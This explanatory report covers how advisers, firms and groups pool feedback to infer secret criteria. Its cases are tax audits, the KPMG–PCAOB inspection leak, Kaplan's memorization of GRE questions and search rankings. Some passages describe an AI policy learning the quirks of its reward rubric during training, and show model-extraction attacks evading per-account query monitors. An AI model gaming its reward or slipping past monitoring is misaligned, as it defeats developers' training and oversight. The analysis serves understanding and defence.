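# How intermediaries that pool feedback uncover secret measurement criteria

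## What hidden criteria are and who pools feedback about them

Tax authorities, test makers and search engines judge people by criteria that they publish only in part. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, does not announce what makes it choose one tax return for an audit over another. A taxpayer has almost no way to find out alone. Sam Brotman's *IRS Audit Statistics 2026* gives an audit rate of about 0.36% of individual returns for tax years 2015 to 2023, and at that rate most people will never be audited. Someone who is audited once cannot tell whether a large charitable deduction, a new business or chance brought it on. An adviser who prepares a thousand ordinary returns a year can expect three or four audits, and can compare the audited returns with the 996 or so others to look for what sets them apart.

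The measurer is the body that scores, ranks, selects or inspects. The measured party is the person, firm or AI system that receives the score and gains from a good one. A hidden criterion is a question, rule, weight or threshold that affects the result but that the measurer does not publish. Feedback is anything a measured party observes that depends on the hidden criterion, such as a score, a rank, an audit or a question seen in a test. The adviser is an intermediary who serves many measured parties and sees the feedback each of them receives. Pooling means combining that feedback to infer the criterion.

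### Why measurers keep criteria secret

Measurers can rarely observe the thing they care about. A tax authority, for example, wants to find unpaid tax, but a return shows only what the taxpayer chose to report. The authority therefore uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as deductions that look large for the income. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes a common pattern in which people change their behaviour to get better treatment under the proxy and the measurer then corrects the rule.

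The general form of the problem is Goodhart's law, which usually says that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes four mechanisms behind the law. Secrecy is meant to counter the adversarial one, in which people deliberately game the chosen proxy.

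Lawmakers have accepted this reasoning for taxes. The U.S. Code (2021) lets the IRS withhold its standards for selecting returns if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. Other measurers also give commercial reasons. New York City parents cannot see how the algorithm that matches children to schools works, and officials defend the secrecy partly by citing the risk of gaming and partly by citing trade secrecy, according to Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*.

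The two legal scholars think measurers use the gaming argument far too freely. Their earlier article, Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, already called blanket versions of it overblown. In the newer one Cofone and Strandburg set out four conditions that must all hold before disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming:

1. The proxy is loose enough to leave room for gaming.
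2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
3. Changing them costs less than the better result is worth.
4. The change improves the proxy without making the person any more deserving of the result.

Nobody can change their age to suit a scoring rule, and a borrower who starts paying on time after learning that late payments count has not gamed anything. Cofone and Strandburg also suspect that some measurers use the risk of gaming as an excuse for secrecy, which can conceal a bad proxy as well as protect a good one. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) presents an economic model in which a firm gains from making its algorithm transparent under a broad set of conditions, even though users respond strategically.

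The case for secrecy is probably strongest for tax audits. A taxpayer can often change an entry on a return at no cost, and making a return look more ordinary doesn't make it more honest. The four conditions concern disclosure by the measurer, but they apply equally to a rule bought from an adviser, because none of them depends on how the measured party learned the rule. They therefore also determine which discoveries an intermediary could sell for gaming.

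### What there is to find out

The simplest hidden criterion is a list of questions. Each leaked question is useful by itself, and a candidate who knows a tenth of the list gets roughly a tenth of the benefit of knowing all of it.

A weighted rule is harder to use in pieces. The IRS's version is the DIF score, and a 1979 report in the archive of NIST, the American standards institute, sets out how it fitted into the process. Staff first checked each return by hand for completeness and obvious errors, and a computer then checked the arithmetic. The computer next scored the return with a formula that indicated how likely it was to contain a tax error. The formula came from discriminant function analysis, a statistical method that looks for the combination of features that best separates two groups, here returns with and without errors. In its simplest form such a score is a sum,

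S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a fact about the return and each w is the weight that the measurer puts on it. The taxpayer knows every x, having written them down. The secret is in the weights. Someone who learns that one of them is large and positive knows which entry to shrink, but may still not know by how much.

That depends on the threshold, the value at which the measurer acts. Suppose a tax authority audits every dentist in a city who reports an income below $90,000. A dentist who discovers the threshold can report $90,001 and avoid an audit, whatever their true income was. The result changes only when the reported income crosses the threshold. An audit at $40,000 and no audit at $200,000 therefore leave a wide range of possible thresholds, and only cases close to the actual threshold narrow that range much.

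Finally, a measurer may publish its standards in full and hide only where and when it will check. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed American companies. It does not reinspect every audit, and a firm that knew which ones would be inspected could take special care over those. In its report on KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) explains that it selects audits by both risk-based and random methods. The IRS's *Compliance presence* page likewise lists random sampling alongside computerized screening. Risk-based selection follows a pattern, so past choices help predict the next one. If selection is properly random, past results reveal only how often it happens, and the only way to know who will be picked next is to get hold of the list.

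### Disclosure and inference

KPMG obtained lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The firm had failed 54% of its PCAOB inspections in 2014, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, one of the board's own inspectors. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, which draws largely on court testimony, Sweet left with confidential records on a hard drive and handed over a list of planned inspections within days of starting the new job. In March 2016 a contact still at the board supplied another list. The audits on it were complete, but KPMG had 45 days to revise the files without flagging the changes. A small group quietly reviewed the most important audits again, and their inspections generally went much better. An order from the SEC, the American securities regulator, shows that the leaks also covered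 the criteria by which the PCAOB chose audits and the areas its inspectors would focus on. KPMG admitted the facts in 2019 and paid a $50 million penalty. The criminal case against individuals was separate, and BTW Media reports that courts later vacated pleas and judgments in it.

This was disclosure, because someone who knew the secret told it. In inference, outsiders reconstruct the secret from its effects, and the PCAOB's selections are an example of this too. In *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, accounting researchers started from public data on which companies' filings the board's staff had looked up. They confirmed that these searches spike during real inspections, then found that they vary predictably with conspicuous events at a company, such as a restatement of its accounts, a change of auditor, a bankruptcy or the departure of the chief financial officer. Using only public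 data, they built a model that predicts inspections among clients of the four largest accounting firms, and its predicted incidence closely matched the inspections that took place.

This falls short of a list of names, because a model can get the incidence about right and still be wrong about particular audits. The researchers also checked their work against a list of KPMG audits inspected in 2016 and drew on transcripts of the criminal trial, so part of their answer came from the leak.

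A leaked list is exact but covers only one year. Thomas Whittle, the KPMG partner who asked Sweet for the list, testified that he worried deficiencies would return if the firm did not have the same information in the next period. An inferred rule is rougher, but people can keep using it to make predictions until the measurer changes the criteria. Inference also needs no insider and often involves no breach of confidence. The rest of this report is mainly about inference.

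Remembered test questions fall between the two. A candidate who repeats a question after the test is revealing a secret, often against the test's rules, but is not an insider and learned the question by taking the test. Each candidate remembers only a few fragments of the test, so someone has to pool them before they are of much use. The test-preparation company Kaplan did this in 1994, when it had employees take a computerized admissions test and memorize questions.

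### From feedback to changed behaviour

A hidden criterion has to affect results that measured parties can see before an intermediary can infer it. The intermediary has to collect those results together with the facts behind them, since it can learn very little from an audit letter without the tax return. It then has to distinguish the criterion's effect from coincidence. It may sell its findings or pass them on in the course of ordinary advice, but the measurer loses nothing until clients act on them.

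It is hard for an outsider to tell whether an intermediary has pooled its clients' feedback and used it to uncover a hidden criterion. *Tax Professionals*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, found in Italian tax records that taxpayers tend to evade more when their tax professional's other customers evade more on average. This could be because professionals carry information from client to client or because people who want to evade tax seek out tolerant professionals, and the evidence supports both explanations. Similar behaviour among one adviser's clients therefore does not prove pooling, and any information that does pass between them may not be about the audit rule.

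What an intermediary adds depends on what its clients cannot see alone. A tax adviser mostly adds knowledge of the returns that the IRS left alone. One such return tells a client almost nothing, but a thousand of them show an adviser what the IRS lets pass. A test candidate sees a question once and cannot know whether it will be used again. A preparation company that talks to candidates from many sittings learns which questions repeat, and can guess from the repeats how many questions there are in total. When a website drops in the search results, its owner cannot tell whether the cause was last week's redesign or a change in the search engine's formula. A search optimizer with two hundred client sites can check whether others dropped on the same day. It can also experiment by changing one page, leaving a similar one as it was, and comparing the results. An admissions consultant can compare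 applications that failed with ones that succeeded. A large accounting firm can pool feedback from its own audits. KPMG needed no informant to know which of its past audits the PCAOB had inspected, while a single company would know at most about its own.

Those being measured can also pool feedback without an intermediary firm. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who used online communities to form coalitions and game the system that manages their work. Uber identified some of the loopholes and kept updating the system to make gaming harder.

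### Why a training run resembles an intermediary

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model through repeated, scored attempts at a task. The model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing outputs, is called the policy. Each complete attempt, such as an answer to a medical question, is a rollout. A program or a second model gives the rollout a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

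A single rollout, like the lone taxpayer, provides one result and no way to tell what caused it, but a training run combines the results of many rollouts. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the models produced 16 rollouts for every prompt, and a judge model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria, to determine its reward. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the 16 from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each answer is scored relative to the others for the same prompt. Suppose four answers end by telling the patient to see a doctor and score 0.7, while the other twelve do not and score 0.5. The average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the four get about +1.7 and the twelve about −0.6, and the updated policy will recommend seeing a doctor more often. The policy has picked up something about the scoring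 rule through comparisons between attempts, much as the adviser does by comparing clients.

Unlike a training run, an adviser has to put a discovery into words and persuade clients to act on it. A training run pools the feedback and changes the policy's behaviour in a single step, and the policy may never represent the criterion in a form that a person could read. The measurers also differ, because a tax authority would prefer that nobody learned from its audits how it selects returns, while an AI developer deliberately provides the scores. The policy cannot learn the task without them, and the developer has to hope that it learns the task rather than the quirks of the scoring.

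## Why pooled observations reveal a hidden rule sooner

People who work in security have long argued about whether hiding a defence makes it stronger. Military planners generally think it does, while many software engineers say there is "no security through obscurity". In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) tried to explain how both groups could be right. He argued that the value of hiding a defence depends on whether attackers are attacking for the first time or repeatedly, how much they learn from each attack, and whether they share what they learn.

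Swire's usual example is a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may well fall in. One who jumps clear will walk round it on the way out and can tell friends where it is, and before long the pit catches nobody. The defender can surprise trespassers again by filling in old pits and digging new ones in unpredictable places, because knowing where the old pits were no longer helps.

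A hidden camera stays secret longer than a pit trap. A pit is useful only if it catches someone, and everyone nearby sees that happen, whereas a trespasser can walk past a camera many times without noticing it. People find out about the camera only when its owner uses the pictures. If the owner posts them online, trespassers can work out from the angle roughly where the camera is. British intelligence had this problem in the First World War, when it wanted to make a decoded German telegram public without revealing that it could read German codes. It made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government.

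A tax authority scores taxpayers in secret, but it gains nothing from a score until it audits someone, and every audit reveals a little about the selection rule.

Swire thought the three factors amounted to how close each attack is to a first attack. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the 2004 article that grew out of the draft has a related idea called "uniqueness", which is that secrecy does much less for a defence that attackers can probe repeatedly and cheaply. Swire's draft imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. Someone with a single copy would be foolish to try any of them, but someone with twelve copies can try them all and lose eleven at most. The clients of a large tax firm are a little like the twelve copies, except that each client bears the cost of their own audit while all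 of them can benefit from what the firm learns.

Knowledge does not always spread, even when it could. Players post the secrets of a new video game online almost at once, but the network security experts whom Swire interviewed reported that news of a weakness often travels surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script they don't understand, and are stuck if a step fails. Attackers may also prefer to keep what they know to themselves. Ghose and Hausken (2006), in *A Strategic Analysis of Information Sharing Among Cyber Attackers*, modelled two hackers who attack the same firm. Each gains from what the other shares but loses by sharing. Sharing is worthwhile in their model only because the hackers can combine what they know to work out things that neither knew. This joint benefit is largest when they contribute about equally.

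An intermediary avoids both difficulties. Clients give a tax adviser their returns and audit letters because they need advice, so they never have to decide whether to share them with each other. They don't have to understand the rule either, since the adviser fills in the return.

How much an attacker learns from each attack is harder to judge. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), security writer Adam Shostack objected that Swire had made this sound too easy to estimate, and argued that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that it is often hard to estimate.

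### A rough formula for the useful life of a secret

For a hidden criterion, all this fits into one line of arithmetic:

useful life ≈ information needed ÷ (observations per period × usable information per observation)

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information provided by the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a rule takes 20 bits to learn and a year of feedback gives one person a tenth of a bit. Someone working alone would need 200 years to learn the rule, while a hundred people who pool their feedback would need two years.

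Pooling increases the number of observations per period. It does nothing to the rule and nothing to the feedback that any one person receives.

Skill affects the other two quantities. A careful adviser learns more from the same audit by noting which lines of the return the auditor asked about, instead of recording only that an audit took place. An adviser who knows how tax authorities think also needs less information, because they can dismiss most of the conceivable rules before looking at any data.

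Pooled feedback is useful only if someone learns enough of the rule to profit from it before the measurer replaces it, and the pool's members can then use the rule for the time that remains. A refresh resets only what it changes, though, and can itself follow a pattern. Swire gives the example of the Enigma cipher, whose settings the Germans changed every day. At one important stage, they never allowed a letter to stand for its neighbour in the alphabet, since that looked too easy to guess. The Allies discovered this habit and so had many fewer settings to test each day.

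The formula is only a guide. It treats every observation as equally informative, though later ones often repeat earlier ones, and it leaves out any delay before feedback arrives.

### The least feedback that can identify a rule

Even a clever observer needs a minimum amount of feedback to identify the rule. Suppose that H rules are equally likely and that each piece of feedback is a yes or a no. After k answers there are 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, and each sequence can identify at most one rule. To identify the right rule with certainty, 2ᵏ must therefore be at least H, so k must be at least log₂(H). Finding one rule among a thousand takes at least 10 answers, and finding one among a million takes at least 20.

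Choosing questions at random and accepting some errors hardly lowers the minimum number of answers an observer needs. Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014), in *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries*, prove that an observer who does this and only has to be right three times in four still needs at least log₂(H) − 1 answers, where H is the number of possible rules.

Because of the logarithm, an adviser must rule out most of the plausible rules to save much feedback. If any of a return's 20 features might count towards an audit, there are 2²⁰ possible rules, a little over a million, and identifying the right one takes 20 bits of feedback. An adviser who is sure that exactly three features count has only 1,140 rules to choose from, which takes just over 10 bits. Ruling out 99.9% of the rules therefore about halves the time needed, as would doubling the number of clients.

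Observers find the rule in the fewest possible questions only if each answer rules out half of the remaining rules. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) contrasts this with the worst case, in which each question eliminates a single rule and the observer may need about as many questions as there are rules. With a thousand rules, finding the right one could take 10 questions or nearly a thousand. Most feedback from real measurers is closer to the worst case because its recipients did not choose the questions.

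### What an audit rate of 1.7% allows

Tax audits show how little one observation can be worth. The audit rate for Italian sole proprietors is about 1.7%, according to Battaglini and colleagues, and for this calculation it can stand as a yearly rate. The most that a yes/no outcome can reveal is its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome was beforehand, which Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, define as the sum of −p log p over the possible outcomes. Here that is

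−0.017 × log₂(0.017) − 0.983 × log₂(0.983) ≈ 0.100 + 0.024 ≈ 0.12 bits.

A year without an audit provides only about 0.02 bits of information, because the client already expected it. An audit provides nearly six bits, but an average client would wait 59 years for one. Together, these average 0.12 bits per client-year (one client observed for one year), so singling out one rule in a thousand takes at least 80 client-years. Even that estimate is very optimistic, because it assumes that the rule alone determines who is audited.

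A more realistic task is to estimate the audit rate itself. Suppose that an adviser wants to be within a quarter of the true value, so between about 1.3% and 2.1%, with 95% confidence. The standard sample-size formula gives

n = 1.96² × (1 − 0.017) ÷ (0.25² × 0.017) ≈ 3,550 client-years.

The main factor is the number of audits seen, which at this point is about 60. Suppose also that the authority changes its rule every three years.

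| Who pools | Clients | Audits seen per year | Years to reach 3,550 client-years | Years left to use the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One taxpayer | 1 | 0.017 | 3,550 | none |
| One adviser | 500 | 8.5 | 7.1 | none |
| Ten such advisers together | 5,000 | 85 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| A large firm | 100,000 | 1,700 | less than one filing season | almost 3 |

The adviser with 500 clients has seen about 25 audits when the rule changes. Those audits place the rate between 1.0% and 2.4%, and the adviser then has to start counting again. Any practice with fewer than about 1,200 clients never collects enough data before the rule changes, however many years it stays in business. The large firm has enough data after its first season, so extra clients would save it almost no time. Pooling therefore most benefits the practices that are just too small to collect enough data in time on their own.

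The table assumes that audits follow promptly. The Italian agency has up to five years to audit a return, and large advisers face the same delay as small ones. If the rule changes every three years, an adviser who has worked out the current rule may be preparing returns that the agency will judge by the next one.

### From one rate to a whole rule

An overall audit rate is hardly a secret, and clients can't use it to decide what to change. Advisers would like to know how the rate varies with what a return contains, which takes far more data to work out.

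Suppose that a tenth of clients claim a home office. To estimate the audit rate for this group as precisely as before, an adviser needs about 3,550 client-years from the group, and so about 35,500 in total. The practice with 500 clients needs 71 years to collect that many, and the firm with 100,000 needs about four months. Now suppose that a tenth of all clients report a loss, independently of whether they claim a home office, so that one client in a hundred has both features. To estimate the audit rate for this combination, the firm needs about 355,000 client-years. Collecting them takes more than three and a half years, and the rule has changed by then.

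These figures assume that the group's rate is still about 1.7%. If the authority audits 17% of the returns with both features, about 300 client-years from that group are enough, because audits are ten times as frequent. The criteria that affect results most are therefore the quickest to learn, which is bad for the measurer because they are also the ones most worth gaming. A pool may take decades to detect a slight preference for auditing one kind of return, but few clients would pay for that information.

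Each added yes/no feature doubles the number of combinations, so ten features produce 1,024 kinds of return, and estimating a separate rate for each would take at least 3.6 million client-years. An adviser who assumes that the rule is a weighted sum, like the IRS's score, doesn't need to do this, because every return gives evidence about every weight it involves. Computer scientists have studied such rules as halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) cites the classic result that the number of random examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and in inverse proportion to the error that the learner will tolerate. Ten features therefore take about ten times as much data as one. The result applies to rules that always give the same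 answer for the same case, so the totals would be higher when selection involves chance.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of how extra complexity increases the data needed to copy a boundary between two outcomes. If the boundary is a straight line through the origin, its slope is the only unknown and two data points are enough. Adding bends outside the region that anyone cares about gives the boundary five unknowns, and copying it then takes at least six points. With further bends, it has nine unknowns and takes ten points. The useful part of the line stays the same throughout, so the extra points are necessary only because the person copying it doesn't know which part is useful.

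Knowing where to look can therefore save many queries. Shafran and colleagues compare two ways of copying a model that recognizes objects in small photographs. One attack makes up its own inputs instead of using real photographs, and takes 20 million queries. An attacker who already has 3,000 photographs like those in the training data can extract a model with those alone. In their experiments, such prior knowledge mattered more than the strategy for choosing queries. I expect the same is true of tax advisers, whose long experience of ordinary returns probably helps them more than a clever statistical method would.

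### When observations overlap

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, measured how much several users learn by combining what they have seen. Cloud companies let customers send cases to a model and pay for each prediction, but keep the model secret. The experiment used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions into final groups called leaves. Ten simulated users attacked the same tree at once, each with a method that searches for the rule behind every leaf. A monitor tracked how much of the space of possible cases each user's queries had covered, then looked for the users who together had covered the most.

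After 1,000 queries each, the best single user had 28% of the model's information by this measure, the best three together had 51%, and the best five together had 69%. The five users made five times as many queries as the single user and covered about two and a half times as much.

Some overlap would occur by chance. If each user had independently covered a random 28% of the space, each would have missed 72%, and k users together would have covered 1 − 0.72ᵏ, which is 63% for three users and 81% for five. The real users seem to have overlapped more than chance would predict, which would make sense because they all used the same method.

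The comparison is rough, with errors in both directions. The best of the ten users had covered 28%, and the others had probably covered less, so 63% and 81% are probably too high as benchmarks. The monitor also picked users who complemented each other, which raises the real figures. It recorded coverage as a box around each user's queries in each leaf, so a box around two users' queries can include space that neither had explored. Coverage also doesn't measure how accurate predictions are. The experiment is good evidence that pooling helps and that the gains shrink, but the exact size of the shortfall means little.

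The experiment is also nine years old. The monitor analysed groups of users, but *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports that most deployed defences still analyse one account at a time.

Krause and Guestrin explain that observations are certain to have diminishing returns if they are independent of each other once the hidden fact is known, as with several noisy thermometers in one room. A new observation then adds at least as much to a small collection as to a larger one that includes all of the small one. Audit outcomes fit this condition fairly well. The hundredth dentist with an ordinary return adds less than the first, and a firm that serves only dentists may learn very little about how the authority treats farmers. A pool of varied clients therefore reveals more than an equally large pool of similar ones.

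Their paper also includes a case of increasing returns. Take two independent coin flips and a third quantity that is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they match. Either flip alone provides no information about the third quantity, but both together determine it. Something similar would happen if a tax authority flagged every freelancer whose reported income differed from what a customer reported paying. The freelancer's tax return and the customer's records might each give no hint of a flag on their own, but an adviser who worked for both could see the mismatch at once.

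Even when each new observation adds less information than the last, the practical value can come all at once. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) points out that people may need several observations before they are convinced to change what they do. An adviser who has seen two audits of clients with home offices would be rash to tell all the others to stop claiming home offices. After 60 audits, that advice may be sound. A secret criterion stops being useful at about the point when acting on the evidence becomes worthwhile. Until then, the measurer may see no change in anyone's behaviour.

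### Records and experiments

The observers so far have taken whatever feedback came to them. An observer who can choose what to submit may need much less feedback. In the dentist example, an adviser knows only that the secret audit threshold lies between $40,000 and $200,000. To locate it to within $1,000 from past records, the adviser needs about 160 dentists with incomes spread evenly across that range.

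The adviser could experiment by having a dentist report $120,000. If the dentist is audited, the threshold is higher; if not, it is at or below that figure. Each test in this binary search halves the remaining range, so eight are enough. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that, for thresholds in general, log₂(m) + 1 chosen tests do as well as m examples that the observer did not choose.

Each test depends on the result of the one before, so a single client, who files one tax return a year, needs eight years to run eight tests. An adviser who pools clients' results can run tests side by side. If twelve dentists report twelve evenly spaced incomes, they divide the range into 13 parts in one year. Twelve more returns the next year divide the part containing the threshold into 13 again, which locates the threshold to within $950. This takes 24 tests instead of eight, but if the rule lasts three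 years, it leaves one year to exploit it.

Most of these returns would be false, and no honest adviser could file them. Changing a web page involves no lie, so experiments are much more practical against search engines than against tax authorities.

Experiments also help separate traits that often occur together. In past records, clients who claim a home office also tend to be self-employed, so it can be very hard to tell which of the two attracts audits. An experimenter can test this by changing one and keeping the other the same.

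Much of the advantage disappears when the measurer's decisions are partly random. Suppose the authority audits only 2% of the dentists below the threshold and none above it. One unaudited return is then almost no evidence of which side of the threshold that income is on. To be 95% sure that a given income is safe, the adviser needs about 150 unaudited returns at that income, so a single step of the binary search takes about 150 clients. Zhu (2023) explains in *Interactive Machine Learning* that choosing one's questions brings large savings mainly when the rule is simple and there is little noise. A classic lower bound shows that when the noise is high enough, choosing questions brings no improvement over passively collected records.

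Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated that someone who chose queries well could copy most halfspaces from Amazon's prediction service for $0.09. With a milder form of noise, in which the service changed some of its answers at random, the cost rose about fortyfold, to $3.65.

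## Test-preparation companies and secret question pools

Pooling remembered questions from a paper test does little to help later candidates, because everyone answers the same questions on the same day and the test maker can then retire them. In November 1993 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American test maker, introduced a computer version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the admissions test for graduate schools. Candidates could take it on almost any day of the year. ETS couldn't write a new test for every day, so it drew each candidate's questions from a stock called the item pool, which it kept in use for months. Candidates who remembered questions could therefore help those who took the test later.

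### How an adaptive test chooses questions

The new GRE was a computerized adaptive test, which adjusts its questions to the candidate. The program works in a loop, which Bungaro, Matteucci and colleagues (2026), in *A new method for cheating detection during computerized adaptive testing*, set out step by step. It asks a question, updates its estimate of the candidate's ability, checks whether it can stop and, if not, chooses the next question. In a common model, the chance of a correct answer is

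P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the candidate's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. The third quantity, a, is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The program learns most from questions near that point, because the result of a very easy or very hard question is almost certain in advance. An adaptive test can therefore be short. The adaptive GRE was about half as long as the paper one, according to Motz (1997), in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*, a federal judge's ruling in the lawsuit that ETS later brought against the test-preparation company Kaplan.

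The program can only use a question once the test maker knows its a and b, which usually requires trying it out on earlier candidates. New questions are slow and expensive to produce, so test makers have a strong reason to keep using old ones.

A year before the launch, two ETS test developers worried that candidates would memorize parts of the pool and combine what they knew, according to court documents quoted in *ETS and Test Cheating* by FairTest, a group critical of standardized testing. When New York state senators asked about the same risk in May 1994, ETS assured them that it used many pools at once. But it used a single pool from November 1993 to September 1994, and replaced it with a second in October.

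### Kaplan's experiment

In August 1994 Jose Ferreira, who ran Kaplan's GRE courses, took the computerized test and sent three employees to take it. They said they just wanted to get a feel for it. Three more took it between 28 October and 15 November, when the second pool was in use, and the lists of questions they remembered overlapped heavily. Kaplan's president, Jonathan Grayer, then approved a larger effort to find out whether the overlap was a local problem. Fifteen more employees took the test in late November and early December. That brought the total to 22 people, in nine cities according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*.

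About ten weeks after ETS introduced the second pool, Ferreira compiled a list of about 200 questions then in use. The list came from the 18 of the 22 who had seen that pool. Kaplan sent it to ETS on 10 December. Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, allegedly answered that the questions were old. Kaplan sent two more employees, who found the same questions still in use.

Kaplan and ETS disagreed about how much of the test Kaplan had. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported Kaplan's estimate as 70% to 80% of the questions. A Kaplan spokeswoman later told The Daily Pennsylvanian that anyone who took the test twice in six months would know half the questions. An ETS spokesman told the same newspaper that there was "no chance" students could have cheated by memorizing questions, because the pools were too large. Cole undermined that claim in a deposition that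 FairTest quotes, where she admitted that in November 1994 "one or two good memorizers" could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. Her admission is probably the best evidence on the point, because she had every reason to say the opposite.

Kaplan exaggerated too. Ferreira told reporters that there had been no organized plan and that a normal student could have done the same, but the company had sent more than a dozen employees across the country within a few weeks. Grayer said Kaplan's students kept reporting the same questions, which Motz thought appeared untrue. Kaplan later acknowledged that it had never had evidence of any student cheating. It had demonstrated that pooling would work, but with feedback collected by its own staff rather than from its customers.

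ETS suspended the computerized test for the last week of December 1994. It offered the test for three weeks in January and for two or three weeks a month from February to August. It also began to rotate question pools, sped up work on new ones, and studied how much candidates' questions overlapped and how much knowing questions in advance raised scores. Cole promised that a smaller proportion of candidates would see each question. ETS had planned to drop the paper GRE in 1997 but postponed this until 1999. Kaplan attributed the delay to its own research, while ETS said it wanted flexibility. FairTest objected that nobody outside ETS had checked whether the new pools were large enough.

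ETS also sued Kaplan. In June 1997 Judge Motz dismissed its claims of fraud, breach of contract and unlawful computer access, but left the copyright claim for trial. He thought a court could find that Kaplan had wanted to discredit computerized testing until it had a good course to sell. Kaplan replied that cheating would hurt its business. In January 1998 Kaplan settled for $150,000 and promised not to memorize and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

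### How quickly a pool becomes known

Suppose that a pool holds M questions, that each candidate sees L of them at random, and that each remembers a share r of what they saw. The chance that one person brings back a particular question is rL/M. As with the simulated users who each missed 72% of a decision tree, the chances of missing it multiply, so the expected share of the pool that n people know between them is

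1 − (1 − rL/M)ⁿ.

Suppose a test draws 30 questions from a pool of 300, and each test-taker remembers half of the questions they see. One person brings back 15 questions, or 5% of the pool. Together, 14 people remember about half of the pool and 20 remember about 64%, but reaching 90% takes 45 people, because later recruits mostly remember questions the group already has. A candidate who studies the list from 20 people would recognize, on average, about 19 of their 30 questions.

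If the pool is ten times as large, it takes about ten times as many people to learn the same share of it. With 3,000 questions, twenty people together know under 10% of the pool, and it takes about 205 people to know 64%.

Kaplan's figures are plausible by this formula. If 200 questions were 75% of the pool, the pool held about 267 questions, and 18 people would have reached that share by remembering about 20 each.

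Kaplan couldn't see the pool, so it presumably estimated its percentage from repeated questions. Suppose nine employees together remember 130 different questions, and the other nine also remember 130, including 65 from the first list. Half of the second group's questions are on the first list, which suggests that the first list covers half the pool and that the pool holds about 260 questions. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking some and seeing how many marked fish are in the next catch. The estimate is too low if some questions come up much more often than others, because the same few questions appear on everyone's list.

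### Why popular questions leak first

In adaptive tests, some questions come up far more often than others. For the model above, the standard measure of how much a question reveals about ability is a²P(1 − P). A question with a discrimination of 2 therefore reveals four times as much as one with a discrimination of 1, if the candidate is equally likely to answer either correctly. A program that always picks the most informative question keeps choosing the same highly discriminating ones. Choe, Chang and Zhang (2021), in *Sequential detection of compromised items*, describe the resulting exposure as highly unbalanced and call it a glaring security problem.

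Suppose 24 of each candidate's 30 questions come from a group of 60 frequently used questions, and the other six come from the remaining 240. Candidates would still remember half the questions they see.

| People who pool | Next candidate's questions known, if use is even | Next candidate's questions known, with favourites | Whole pool known, with favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16% | 5% |
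| 2 | 10% | 29% | 9% |
| 5 | 23% | 55% | 18% |
| 20 | 64% | 84% | 38% |

When the program favours some questions, twenty people know much less of the pool than they would if it used every question equally. They still know more of the next candidate's test, because the questions they don't know are mostly ones that hardly anybody is given. A test maker who counts only the share of the pool that has leaked would badly underestimate the damage. The row for two people also makes Cole's remark about one or two good memorizers easy to believe.

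Adaptive tests also help organized groups because people of similar ability tend to get similar questions. Strong candidates report the hard ones. A customer who already knows the first few answers will soon get hard questions too, so a service benefits most from recruiting high scorers, such as the experts who took the test for Kaplan.

### What exposure control can do

Test makers try to spread the use of questions more evenly, which they call exposure control. Under the Sympson–Hetter method, when the program picks a popular question, it asks that question only with a certain probability and otherwise moves on to another. Another method, a-stratification, saves the most discriminating questions for late in the test, when the program has a better estimate of the candidate's ability and can use them where they are most informative.

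Suppose that a lottery in the example above limits each favourite to one candidate in five, and the other questions replace it equally often. Two people who pool would then know 12% of the next candidate's test instead of 29%, and twenty people would know 67% instead of 84%. Exposure control therefore protects well against a couple of friends but much less well against an organized group. Even if every question were used equally often, twenty people would know at least 64%, because every candidate has to see 30 of the 300 questions. One of ETS's test designers had written before the launch that no amount of exposure control could rule out an organized group. A program that passes over its best questions also needs a longer test to be equally precise.

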